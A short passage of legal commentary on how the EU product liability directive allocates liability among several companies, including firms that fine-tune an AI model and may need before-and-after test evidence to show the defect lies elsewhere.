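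The directive deals better with cases involving several companies, at least after an injury. If more than one is liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can settle their shares afterwards. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. This defence is reasonable for someone who has fitted new tyres to a car, but a company that has fine-tuned a model will find it harder to use, because it would have to show that its training left the relevant behaviour unchanged. The best evidence would be the same tests run on the model before and after the change, so the company has good reason to keep a copy of the original weights, or at least access to the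 original model.
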